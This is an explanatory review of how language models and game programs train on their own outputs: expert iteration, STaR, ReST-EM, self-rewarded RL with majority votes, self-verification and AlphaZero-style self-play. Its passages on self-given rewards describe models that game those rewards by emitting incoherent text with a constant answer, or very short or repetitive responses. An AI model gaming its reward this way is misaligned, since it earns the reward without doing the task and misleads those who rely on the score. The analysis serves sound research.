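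Quotas can also limit how many generated samples each category contributes. Yi and colleagues selected the top 10% separately for each digit because the easiest digits to generate would otherwise have dominated. The limit of two projects per brief in the game experiment works similarly. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on an easy task and 5% of the time on a hard one. Eight attempts at each average 6.4 correct answers to the easy task and 0.4 to the hard one, a ratio of 16 to 1. Keeping at most two per task reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1.

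With this limit in place, the number of training briefs for which the game model produced at least one accepted project rose from 48 of 111 in the first round to 77 in the second and 101 in the third. The limit only removes surplus projects from easy briefs, so it cannot explain the increase alone. The model must also have started solving more of the hard briefs within eight attempts.

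## Expert iteration: training on the results of search

Expert iteration trains a model to produce on its first attempt answers that it could previously find only by searching or by checking many attempts. The next search starts from a better model and can find answers that the previous search missed. The game-writing model improved this way over its three rounds. The method comes from programs that play board games.

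### Tree search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to play Hex without any human games. The network, which they called the apprentice, chooses a move immediately. The expert is a slower player that uses tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far.

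Each round has three steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from those positions and records the moves it prefers.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those moves from the position alone.

The next expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to explore, so the same amount of search gives more accurate estimates of those moves. Suppose the expert can run 1,000 simulated games in a position with 50 legal moves. If it divides them equally, each move gets 20, and the estimated win rate of a move that wins half its games has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the apprentice rules out all but five moves, each of those gets 200 games, and the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

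Later apprentices, playing without search, beat earlier experts, so the strength of the original search did not limit how strong the apprentices could become. The final player combined the network with search and defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. AlphaGo Zero learned Go using much the same loop.

### Repeated sampling in language models

For a language model, the search can be as simple as writing answers and checking them. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to teach step-by-step reasoning to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only about ten with worked reasoning. In each round, the model read the worked examples, then wrote reasoning and an answer for every question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and used the newly trained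 model to generate the next round's data.

When the model got a question wrong, they also gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the new reasoning reached the answer, they added it to the training data without the hint.

| Method | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
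| Training to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the final score almost matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times as large. The smaller model remained weak on GSM8K, where its training data covered only 28.7% of the problems even with hints.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop, called ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. STaR had generated one answer per question by always choosing the most probable next token. ReST-EM sampled 32 answers to each of 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct answers per problem and, like Zelikman and colleagues, restarted training from the original model in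 each round.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. Here the target for each problem is the model's current distribution with the wrong answers removed. A model that learned this target perfectly would solve the problem every time after one round. Further rounds help because the model learns the target imperfectly, and because what it learns from some problems can help with others.

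Singh and colleagues tested whether several rounds were better than one large one. The largest model scored 41.0% on new MATH problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples per problem. The difference is small, and they could not afford to repeat the runs to measure the noise.

Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's solutions with training on human ones, using one solution of each kind for about 5,000 problems. Training on the model's solutions worked better. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. The method still relied on outside information, because answer keys were used to choose which of the model's solutions to keep.

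### Problems at the edge of ability

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts (its pass@32). At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 3%, and raising it to 81% would take about 1,640 attempts. When the success rate is 95%, the model produces plenty of correct solutions but has little left to learn from them. Most of the progress therefore has to come from problems the model solves occasionally.

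Training on easier problems can bring harder ones into this range. Suppose the model gets each step of a problem right half the time, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. It then solves a four-step problem 6% of the time and a ten-step problem 0.1% of the time. In 32 attempts at each, it will probably solve the four-step problem but not the ten-step one. If training on the four-step solutions raises its accuracy per step to 80%, its success rate on ten-step problems rises to 11%. Its chance of solving a ten-step problem at least once in 32 attempts rises from 3% to 97%, although it has not yet been trained on a ten-step solution.

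Something similar happened when Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J to add numbers of one to five digits. At first the model got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, it generally had to become good at sums of one length before it improved at sums one digit longer. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps.

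The game-writing experiment gives more direct evidence that better models produce better training data. Zhou and colleagues replaced the first round's 67 successful projects with 67 from a later model, covering the same briefs. After training on the replacements, 22.4% of new games launched cleanly, compared with 13.6% after training on the originals. The advantage therefore came from the quality of the projects rather than their number.

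Singh and colleagues found improvements at every level of difficulty, with the largest on MATH problems that the starting model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The gains were smaller on problems it solved less often, as expected given that sampling yields fewer correct solutions to them.

### The dispute over reach

Researchers disagree about whether training on successful samples gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones reliable. Much of the evidence comes from RL, which is closely related to expert iteration but updates the model continuously instead of in separate rounds and usually also makes failed answers less probable.

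Yue and colleagues, who found that starting models overtake RL-trained ones at large k, also compared which problems each model solved. On the AIME 2024 contest, the starting model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Because a correct maths answer can be a lucky guess, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The starting model solved 25 of these, and gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Guessing therefore cannot explain much of the starting model's success on those problems.

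They also tested a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and it did better than its starting model at every k. This suggests that the limit they found comes from the source of the solutions, since a model with the same architecture could learn more from a stronger model's solutions.

The best-known reply is ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, who trained for much longer on a more varied set of tasks. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, calls it the clearest case for new abilities, because the trained model had higher pass@k throughout and solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. Strozzi objects that the starting model may have scored zero on those problems because it was given too few samples. That is a fair objection to any individual zero, but it does not explain the higher pass@k across the whole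 range.

Strozzi tested expert iteration on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and had to write a program that also worked on hidden examples. An exact checker selected the successful programs for training. After two rounds, the model did better than its starting version when each had 8 attempts per task, but worse when each had 64.

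| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The starting model did better at 64 attempts in all four training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Strozzi trained each round only on the newest samples, to expose any collapse. That choice may have contributed to the narrowing, along with the selection of successful samples.

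Other loops have not shown the same loss. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tested. Zhou and colleagues kept their reference projects in the training data throughout, and the share of 25 new game briefs that the model could solve within 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. Even with more attempts, the starting model could at most match that result. It had failed four of the briefs in all 32 attempts, but Zhou and colleagues estimate that 25 to 35 of its attempts would equal one from the trained model. The gain on those four therefore looks more like a large increase in reliability than an entirely new ability.

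Formal theorem proving is a useful test because the proof checker Lean verifies every step, so a lucky guess can't count as a success. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO, an RL method that compares attempts within a group, improved single-attempt accuracy but often failed to improve success over many attempts and sometimes reduced it. An exact verifier therefore does not prevent training from narrowing the range of proofs a model produces. In the same paper, giving extra reward to unlikely correct proofs raised success over many attempts, which suggests that the narrowing comes partly from the training method and is not inherent in learning from one's own successes.

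The newest evidence is also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that RL lets a model solve essentially no problems that it couldn't solve before. One pair of models is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since most of the earlier crossings that Chen Yang retested could have been noise.

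By contrast, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they also trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability. Their result shows that a little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it can't show that the model would have made the same gain without that help.

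Making a model more reliable can also extend the range of problems it can solve, and part of the disagreement comes from treating the two as opposites. In the example with several steps per problem, a model with 50% accuracy per step would solve a 50-step problem about once in 10^15 attempts. At 98% accuracy per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. Training would only have improved its reliability at steps it could already perform, yet it could now solve a problem that it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts. This depends on short and long problems using the same steps, as they do in addition. Zelikman and colleagues found that after they added longer sums to the training data, GPT-J could also solve many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

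Testing pass@k on a fixed set of contest problems can miss this kind of progress, especially if the problems require rare ideas rather than longer chains of familiar steps, though it does show when a model loses solutions during training. The evidence so far suggests that a few rounds of training on one set of problems mostly make the model more reliable. Larger gains in the range of problems it can solve seem to require either outside solutions or new problems that get harder as the model improves.

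### When no attempt succeeds

A model trained only on its successes learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The same is true under GRPO, which weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero. All eight attempts fail 66% of the time on a problem with a 5% success rate, and 92% of the time on one with a 1% success rate.

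A failed group therefore doesn't directly make the wrong answer more likely. Zhou argues that the model loses its rare correct answers through training on other problems, which changes the same parameters and makes its outputs less varied. The loss comes from finite sampling, because with unlimited samples RL would strengthen any correct answer with a nonzero probability.

Some models are too weak to start the loop. Zelikman and colleagues could not start it with GPT-2, even for arithmetic. Hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32% in one round. They helped less on CommonsenseQA and hardly at all on GSM8K. In early tests, Singh and colleagues found that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, and they left hints out of ReST-EM.

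Another remedy is to use a teacher's solutions, as Cai and colleagues did. Their choice of problems also matters. They avoided training only on problems that the model had failed 256 times, because nearly all groups of attempts at them would have given no signal. When such problems were common, they mixed in easier ones and moved towards the hardest only as the model improved.

### When the loop keeps finding the same solutions

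Suppose a model proves a theorem one way 30% of the time and another way 1% of the time. In 32 attempts, it will produce the common proof about ten times and will usually miss the rare one. Training on these samples makes the model more likely to produce the common proof, although the rare one might contain an idea that would help it prove other theorems.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* counteracts this by giving more reward to correct proofs that the model is unlikely to generate. It also found that taking more training steps on each batch helps, because the model soon learns little more from the likely proofs and the later steps act mainly on the unlikely ones. Together, these changes made the model's proofs more varied and improved its success rate across a range of attempt counts.

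Zhou instead protects rare solutions on the problems where training is likely to lose them. The starting model attempts each problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the problem goes through ordinary RL. If none does, training replaces the reward with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the model's behaviour on that problem as close to the original as possible. In three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO. The method can preserve rare solutions but can't discover missing ones, and it has to be applied early. Yue and colleagues found that raising the temperature of a model after RL training did not restore the advantage the starting model had when many attempts were allowed.

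Collecting varied solutions may not be enough. In Strozzi's experiment, the average number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, but the trained model still fell behind at 64 attempts.

Repetition also causes overfitting when the set of problems is small. In ReST-EM's second round, accuracy on the APPS training problems kept rising while accuracy on new ones fell. Accuracy on MATH, which has about three times as many problems, continued to improve. Singh and colleagues found that restarting from the original model in each round, instead of continuing from the latest one, gave similar results on APPS but much better results on a different programming benchmark. Restarting did not prevent the decline on APPS, where stopping after one round would have been better.

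### When the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong

A check on the final answer can accept faulty reasoning, particularly when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. Its guesses are right on another 12% of the questions, so 23% of the reasoning that passes the check is faulty. With yes-or-no questions, the figure would be 43%.

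Sampling more varied answers can lead a model to reach more correct answers through bad reasoning. This happened when Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J using temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of hints, hoping to solve more of the training problems. In arithmetic, the model's written working also gradually became meaningless. Always taking the most probable token gave consistently better models. ReST-EM sampled from PaLM 2 at a temperature of 0.7 and still improved it, so the risk depends on the model and the task. GPT-J was a much weaker reasoner than PaLM 2, and a larger share of its correct answers probably came from luck.

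A stricter check deals with the problem more directly. Strozzi's checker accepted a program for training only if it also worked on examples the model had not seen. With 64 attempts, the starting model found a program that fitted both visible examples for 79.0% of the easier tasks, but one that also worked on the hidden examples for only 68.0%. For the 11% of tasks that make up the difference, a loop that checked only the visible examples would have had only wrong programs to train on.

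## When the learner judges its own samples

Expert iteration relies on answer keys, unit tests or game engines, all of which supply information the learner lacks. Many problems have no such check, so researchers have tried letting the learner judge its own samples. It can do this indirectly, by favouring the answers it gives most often or most confidently, or directly, by checking whether an answer is correct. These judgements can help the learner make better use of the information it already has about the world, but by the data processing inequality they cannot add to that information.

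### The generation-verification gap

A model's judgement is useful for training if the model is better at picking good answers than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) studies this difference as the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's outputs improve when its own judgement selects or reweights them.

The simplest way to pick an answer is by majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts is then right with probability 0.6⁵ + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 10 · 0.6³ · 0.4², or 68%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. The vote amplifies whichever answer the model favours, and more attempts amplify it further. With 25 attempts, the majority is right 85% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

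The gap for a whole set of questions depends on how often the favoured answer is right. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on another 30. Its single-attempt accuracy is 54%, and five votes raise this to 57%, a gap of 3 points. With unlimited votes, accuracy reaches 70%. If there were 50 questions of each kind, voting would not change average accuracy, and if most of the questions were hard, voting would lower it.

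Training closes this gap. A model that learned to give its most common answer every time would score 70% on single attempts, but voting could not improve on that because its attempts would always agree.

### Sharpening and coverage

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang et al., 2025) analyses this kind of training as sharpening the model towards the response it scores highest, for example by the probability it gives each response.

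A model that learns from selected samples must first produce the highest-scoring response to a prompt before it can learn from it. A response with a probability of 1% takes 100 attempts on average, and one with a probability of one in a billion takes a billion, which is impractical. Huang and colleagues therefore require coverage. Let π(y*) be the probability that the original model gives to its highest-scoring response. Coverage means that the average of 1/π(y*) over all prompts is not too large. They also show that RL with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement.

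Coverage ensures only that training can reach the response the model rates highest. If that response is wrong, sharpening makes the model give it more consistently.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes as the reward in RL. Their main model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, attempted each problem 32 times, and an attempt received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. They compared this with RL that rewarded correct answers, and tested both on contest problems outside the training sets.

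At its peak, the self-rewarded model was about twice as accurate as the original. When it trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 from past AIME contests, it matched the model trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it initially did as well as that model, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Its peak was 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true answers. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to collapse.

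The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, so it gave no sign of the problem. A model that answers 0 to every question gets full reward because its attempts always agree. Shafayat and colleagues' model came very close to this. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, it responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. RL that compares attempts cannot correct such a model, because every attempt gets the same reward.

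Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. They needed to hold out only 1% of DAPO with true answers to tell when to stop training. Taking the majority answers from the original model once and keeping them as fixed labels gave similar accuracy and much more stable training. With fixed labels, the model can no longer increase its reward by changing which answer counts as right. Training only on the one-third of problems where the original model's attempts agreed most also prevented collapse for at least three passes through the data.

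### Other self-given rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five different rewards. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
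| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability per token | Repetition |

These failures follow from how the rewards are calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response 0.003%, so rewarding probability favours short responses. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its score by repeating tokens that are easy to predict. Tuning changed when the collapse happened but almost never prevented it. The most stable settings delayed it until about step 1,000.

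The starting model also made a large difference. Under majority voting, a Llama base model failed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on reasoning stayed stable. He and colleagues attribute the timing to how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from RL with true answers, so they suggest using a short self-rewarded run to choose a model for full training. They say this test needs no true answers, but they define collapse by how often the self-given rewards match rewards based on true answers. Without those answers, the test would need another way to detect collapse.

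Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, likewise found that success depended on earlier training. Majority voting helped only models with extra pre-training on mathematics, and self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting they tried. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked examples with full reasoning. Majority-vote rewards then improved the model substantially, but not when the worked examples contained only final solutions. They suggest that the full examples helped because the model's reasoning then supported its answers more often.

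### What sharpening leaves unexplained

He and colleagues also analysed how majority-vote training changes the answers to a single problem. Suppose the current majority answer has probability p, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training optimised the reward fully in each round, the new probability would be

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, so it moves in the same direction more slowly. If the majority answer never changes, the model eventually gives it every time.

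Experiments on single problems mostly fit this account. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

But this kind of sharpening can't explain why a model gives the same answer to every problem. If the model settled on the answer it initially favoured for each problem, it would still give different answers to different problems. Its accuracy on the training problems would end at the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-attempt accuracy.

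He et al. varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, all drawn from DAPO, and trained for 600 steps each time. Training was stable with 128 or fewer problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on a test set of 40 contest problems, without their answers, was also stable and improved accuracy.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this through the parameters that problems share. In a simple mathematical model, each problem has its own parameter and two possible answers, plus and minus. Another parameter, shared by all the problems, moves their answers in the same direction. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a general preference for a certain number or format.

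The learner attempts a problem three times, and training rewards the majority answer. If the learner answers plus with probability p, training moves it towards plus at an average speed of

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The speed is zero at p = 0.5, where both answers are equally likely to win the vote. It peaks at 0.096 when p is 0.79 and falls as p approaches 1. Below p = 0.5 it is negative, so training moves the learner towards minus.

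Suppose the learner favours plus with probability 0.62 on half the problems and minus with probability 0.62 on the other half. The two groups pull the shared parameter in opposite directions with equal strength, 0.058, so they cancel. Chance variation in the samples then shifts the learner slightly towards plus on every problem. In the plus group, the probability of plus rises to 0.67 and the pull to 0.075. In the minus group, the probability of minus falls to 0.57 and the pull to 0.036. The total pull now favours plus, so the shift grows. If both groups start above 0.79, the same shift weakens the plus group's pull and strengthens the minus group's, so the imbalance corrects itself.

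With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives some from every problem. More problems therefore take longer to become confident, and the shared shift has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the learner ends up giving the same answer to all of them:

N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · ln(0.096/F₀))

Here λ measures how strongly the answers depend on the shared parameter, F₀ is the speed at the start of training, and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.62, the formula gives a critical number of about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. With far more problems than that, the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. The critical number rose with initial confidence, from 189 at 0.54 to 8,740 at 0.75.

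He and colleagues found a threshold between 128 and 512 problems, which fits this explanation. But the similarity to 510 means little, because nobody has measured λ for their language model. The theory may also explain why Shafayat and colleagues could train safely on the problems where the original model agreed with itself most.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer that compared the sums of two groups of digits. The network never collapsed when it had no parameter that could push all answers the same way, and adding such a parameter back caused collapse. Predicting collapse was harder. Ding briefly trained the networks on examples with true answers and measured them before RL began. These measurements ranked the risks of collapse fairly well but underestimated them, and one network with a predicted risk of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained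 language models, so the evidence for the mechanism is much stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

Ding also tried rewarding the transformer for balancing its answers between plus and minus. This stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers began following a pattern unrelated to the task.

### How wrong votes can still train well

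Self-given rewards often work well early in training even though many of the majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the combined update from a whole batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

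A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many others push the model in the same wrong direction. Suppose 200 correct votes each move the model one unit in the same useful direction, and 56 wrong votes each move it one unit in unrelated directions. The correct votes add up to 200 units, while the wrong ones mostly cancel and leave about √56, or 7.5 units. If all the wrong votes pushed in the same harmful direction, they would add up to 56.

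Wilson and colleagues measured these updates for five language models. After they corrected for the limited number of problems, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model, 76 of 256 problems had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those problems.

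They also deliberately reversed some of the true-answer rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the average direction of the update intact, but reversing 20% by a rule based on response length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct update from about 1 to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the rule reversed about 31%, the update pointed away from the correct direction.

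This explanation requires enough correct votes to provide a useful signal, so it can't explain an experiment in which He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong and still improved its accuracy on two contest sets. They suggest that the model became more decisive in general, which helped on other problems where it already favoured the right answer.

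Ding's theory of collapse is compatible with these results, because both explanations depend on whether errors share a direction. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first 20 training steps, while the collapses on DAPO took hundreds of steps. Even in the first 20, the errors from different steps were slightly aligned and accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. Each update can therefore be nearly right while a small common error builds up over a long run.

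Results differ more on whether to keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels were stable and worked about as well as changing ones. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model but gave much less of the useful update. Their runs were too short to show the benefit of fixed labels in preventing a later collapse.

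### Asking the model to check an answer

A model can also read a finished answer and judge whether it is correct. This works best when checking is much easier than solving. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic.

He et al. trained two small models on Countdown using the models' own verdicts as rewards. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps but then recovered, and the models kept improving. An instruction-tuned version improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The base version of the same model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so a model may check its answers poorly even when the task is easy to check. He et al. call this reward external, but it is not external in the sense used here, because the learner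 makes the judgement.

*Self-Verified Distillation* applied self-checking to mathematics, science and programming. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, then checked each one for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. It repeated each check up to five times and kept only the solutions that passed every time.

Requiring a solution to pass repeated checks can make a weak judge much more selective. Suppose each check accepts 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. If 15 checks were independent, 46% of correct solutions would pass all of them, but only 0.05% of wrong ones. In practice, the same model makes every judgement, so a wrong solution that it consistently misjudges can pass all 15.

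With eight solutions per problem and five repetitions of each check, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and 6.7 on another mathematics contest. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics appears to be the sum of these two numbers, not their average. The evidence that the checks mattered is clearest in programming, where training on unchecked solutions made the model worse. When the model wrote only a few solutions per problem, stricter checking could leave too few for training.

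*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (2025) proves that filtering samples by the model's own confidence can keep errors bounded over repeated rounds, even without new real data. Such a guarantee holds only if confidence remains a useful guide to quality. Training that rewards confidence or agreement can make confidence a less reliable guide, because the model can get the reward without being right.

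The favourable and unfavourable results therefore came from different conditions. *Self-Verified Distillation* used one round, so the model that judged the solutions did not change while judging them. It also used problems with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. In the majority-vote experiments that collapsed, the learner changed its own labels hundreds of times, and nothing stopped training when accuracy began to fall.

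### The remaining gap to true answers

Even when a model's own rewards work, rewards based on true answers usually work better. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote rewards raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and true-answer rewards raised it by 26.2. But when each problem's answer was the majority of 64 attempts, the gains were only 2.6 points with majority-vote rewards and 9.9 with true-answer rewards. Self-rewarded training mainly made the model more consistent, while training with true answers also did more to correct the answers the model favoured.

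*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* compared training on a model's own verdicts with training on true answers, using logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Models from Google's Gemma 3 family judged their own solutions several times, and training made the solutions they accepted more likely than those they rejected. The comparison used the same procedure but replaced the models' verdicts with true answers.

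| Model and training | Accuracy before training | With own judgement | With true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| 12 billion parameters, one round | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smaller model gained about 62% as much from its own judgement as from true answers, after one round and after two. The larger model gained 87% as much, but it also used a more demanding method, revising rejected solutions until it accepted them. A 1-billion-parameter model did not improve with the same revision method, partly because it often replaced correct solutions with wrong ones.

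True answers mattered more late in training than early. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 53.3% when it used its own judgement on the easy puzzles and then true answers on the harder ones, the same as with true answers throughout. When it used true answers first and its own judgement later, it reached at most 48.0%.

The puzzles are also easier to judge than many real problems. When the same model trained on a broader set of reasoning questions, including proofs and other questions without a simple final answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. This is probably because the model could not reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but faulty ones.

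## Self-play: when the learner also generates its opponents or tasks

In self-play, the learner generates its own problems or opponents, whereas people usually supply the questions even when a model judges its own answers. Self-play lets the learner keep finding new practice material as it improves, but it may also practise on broken or useless material.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single neural network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate between −1 and 1 of whether the player to move will win. Training repeats four steps:

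1. The program plays games against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. It chooses each move with a probability based on how often the simulations tried it.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. The network trains to predict the search's preferences and the winner from each position.

Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. For example, P/(1 + N) is 0.01 for a move with a probability of 0.6 that the search has tried 59 times, and 0.02 for an untried move with a probability of 0.02. The search therefore tries some moves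 that the network gives a low probability. If one of them leads to good positions, its average rises and the search returns to it.

If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 but 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations try it, training pushes that probability towards 0.63. As in expert iteration, the network learns from choices that are better than its initial move probabilities. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games.

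Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-trained one, but the self-trained player beat it within 24 hours of training.

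AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Training, however, took a lot of hardware, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games and 64 newer ones updating the networks.

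AlphaGo Zero trained only on games played by its own recent versions, with no human games. This resembles the replacement procedure that makes generative models collapse, but a generative model has to preserve a distribution it can no longer observe, while AlphaGo Zero only has to win, and the rules provide a correct result after every game. It also tries moves it would not otherwise choose, which helps keep alternatives from disappearing from its play.

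### What the opponent adds

The rules determine who won, but a learner gains little from a result that was almost certain in advance. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above its opponent wins 99% of the time. The effect of a small improvement on the win rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current win rate. This product is 0.25 against an equal opponent and 0.0099 against one rated 800 points lower, so the same improvement raises the win rate about 25 times as much against the equal opponent.

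*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play suits games in which each player has a single level of strength. A fixed opponent soon becomes too weak to learn from, but a copy of the learner improves at the same rate as the learner.

An equal opponent can also share the learner's mistakes. After ten hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a corner sequence that included a weak move. It could win with that sequence as long as its opponent, which had the same weaknesses, didn't exploit the weak move. It later abandoned the sequence, presumably because its play had improved enough to expose the flaw.

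### When self-play goes in circles
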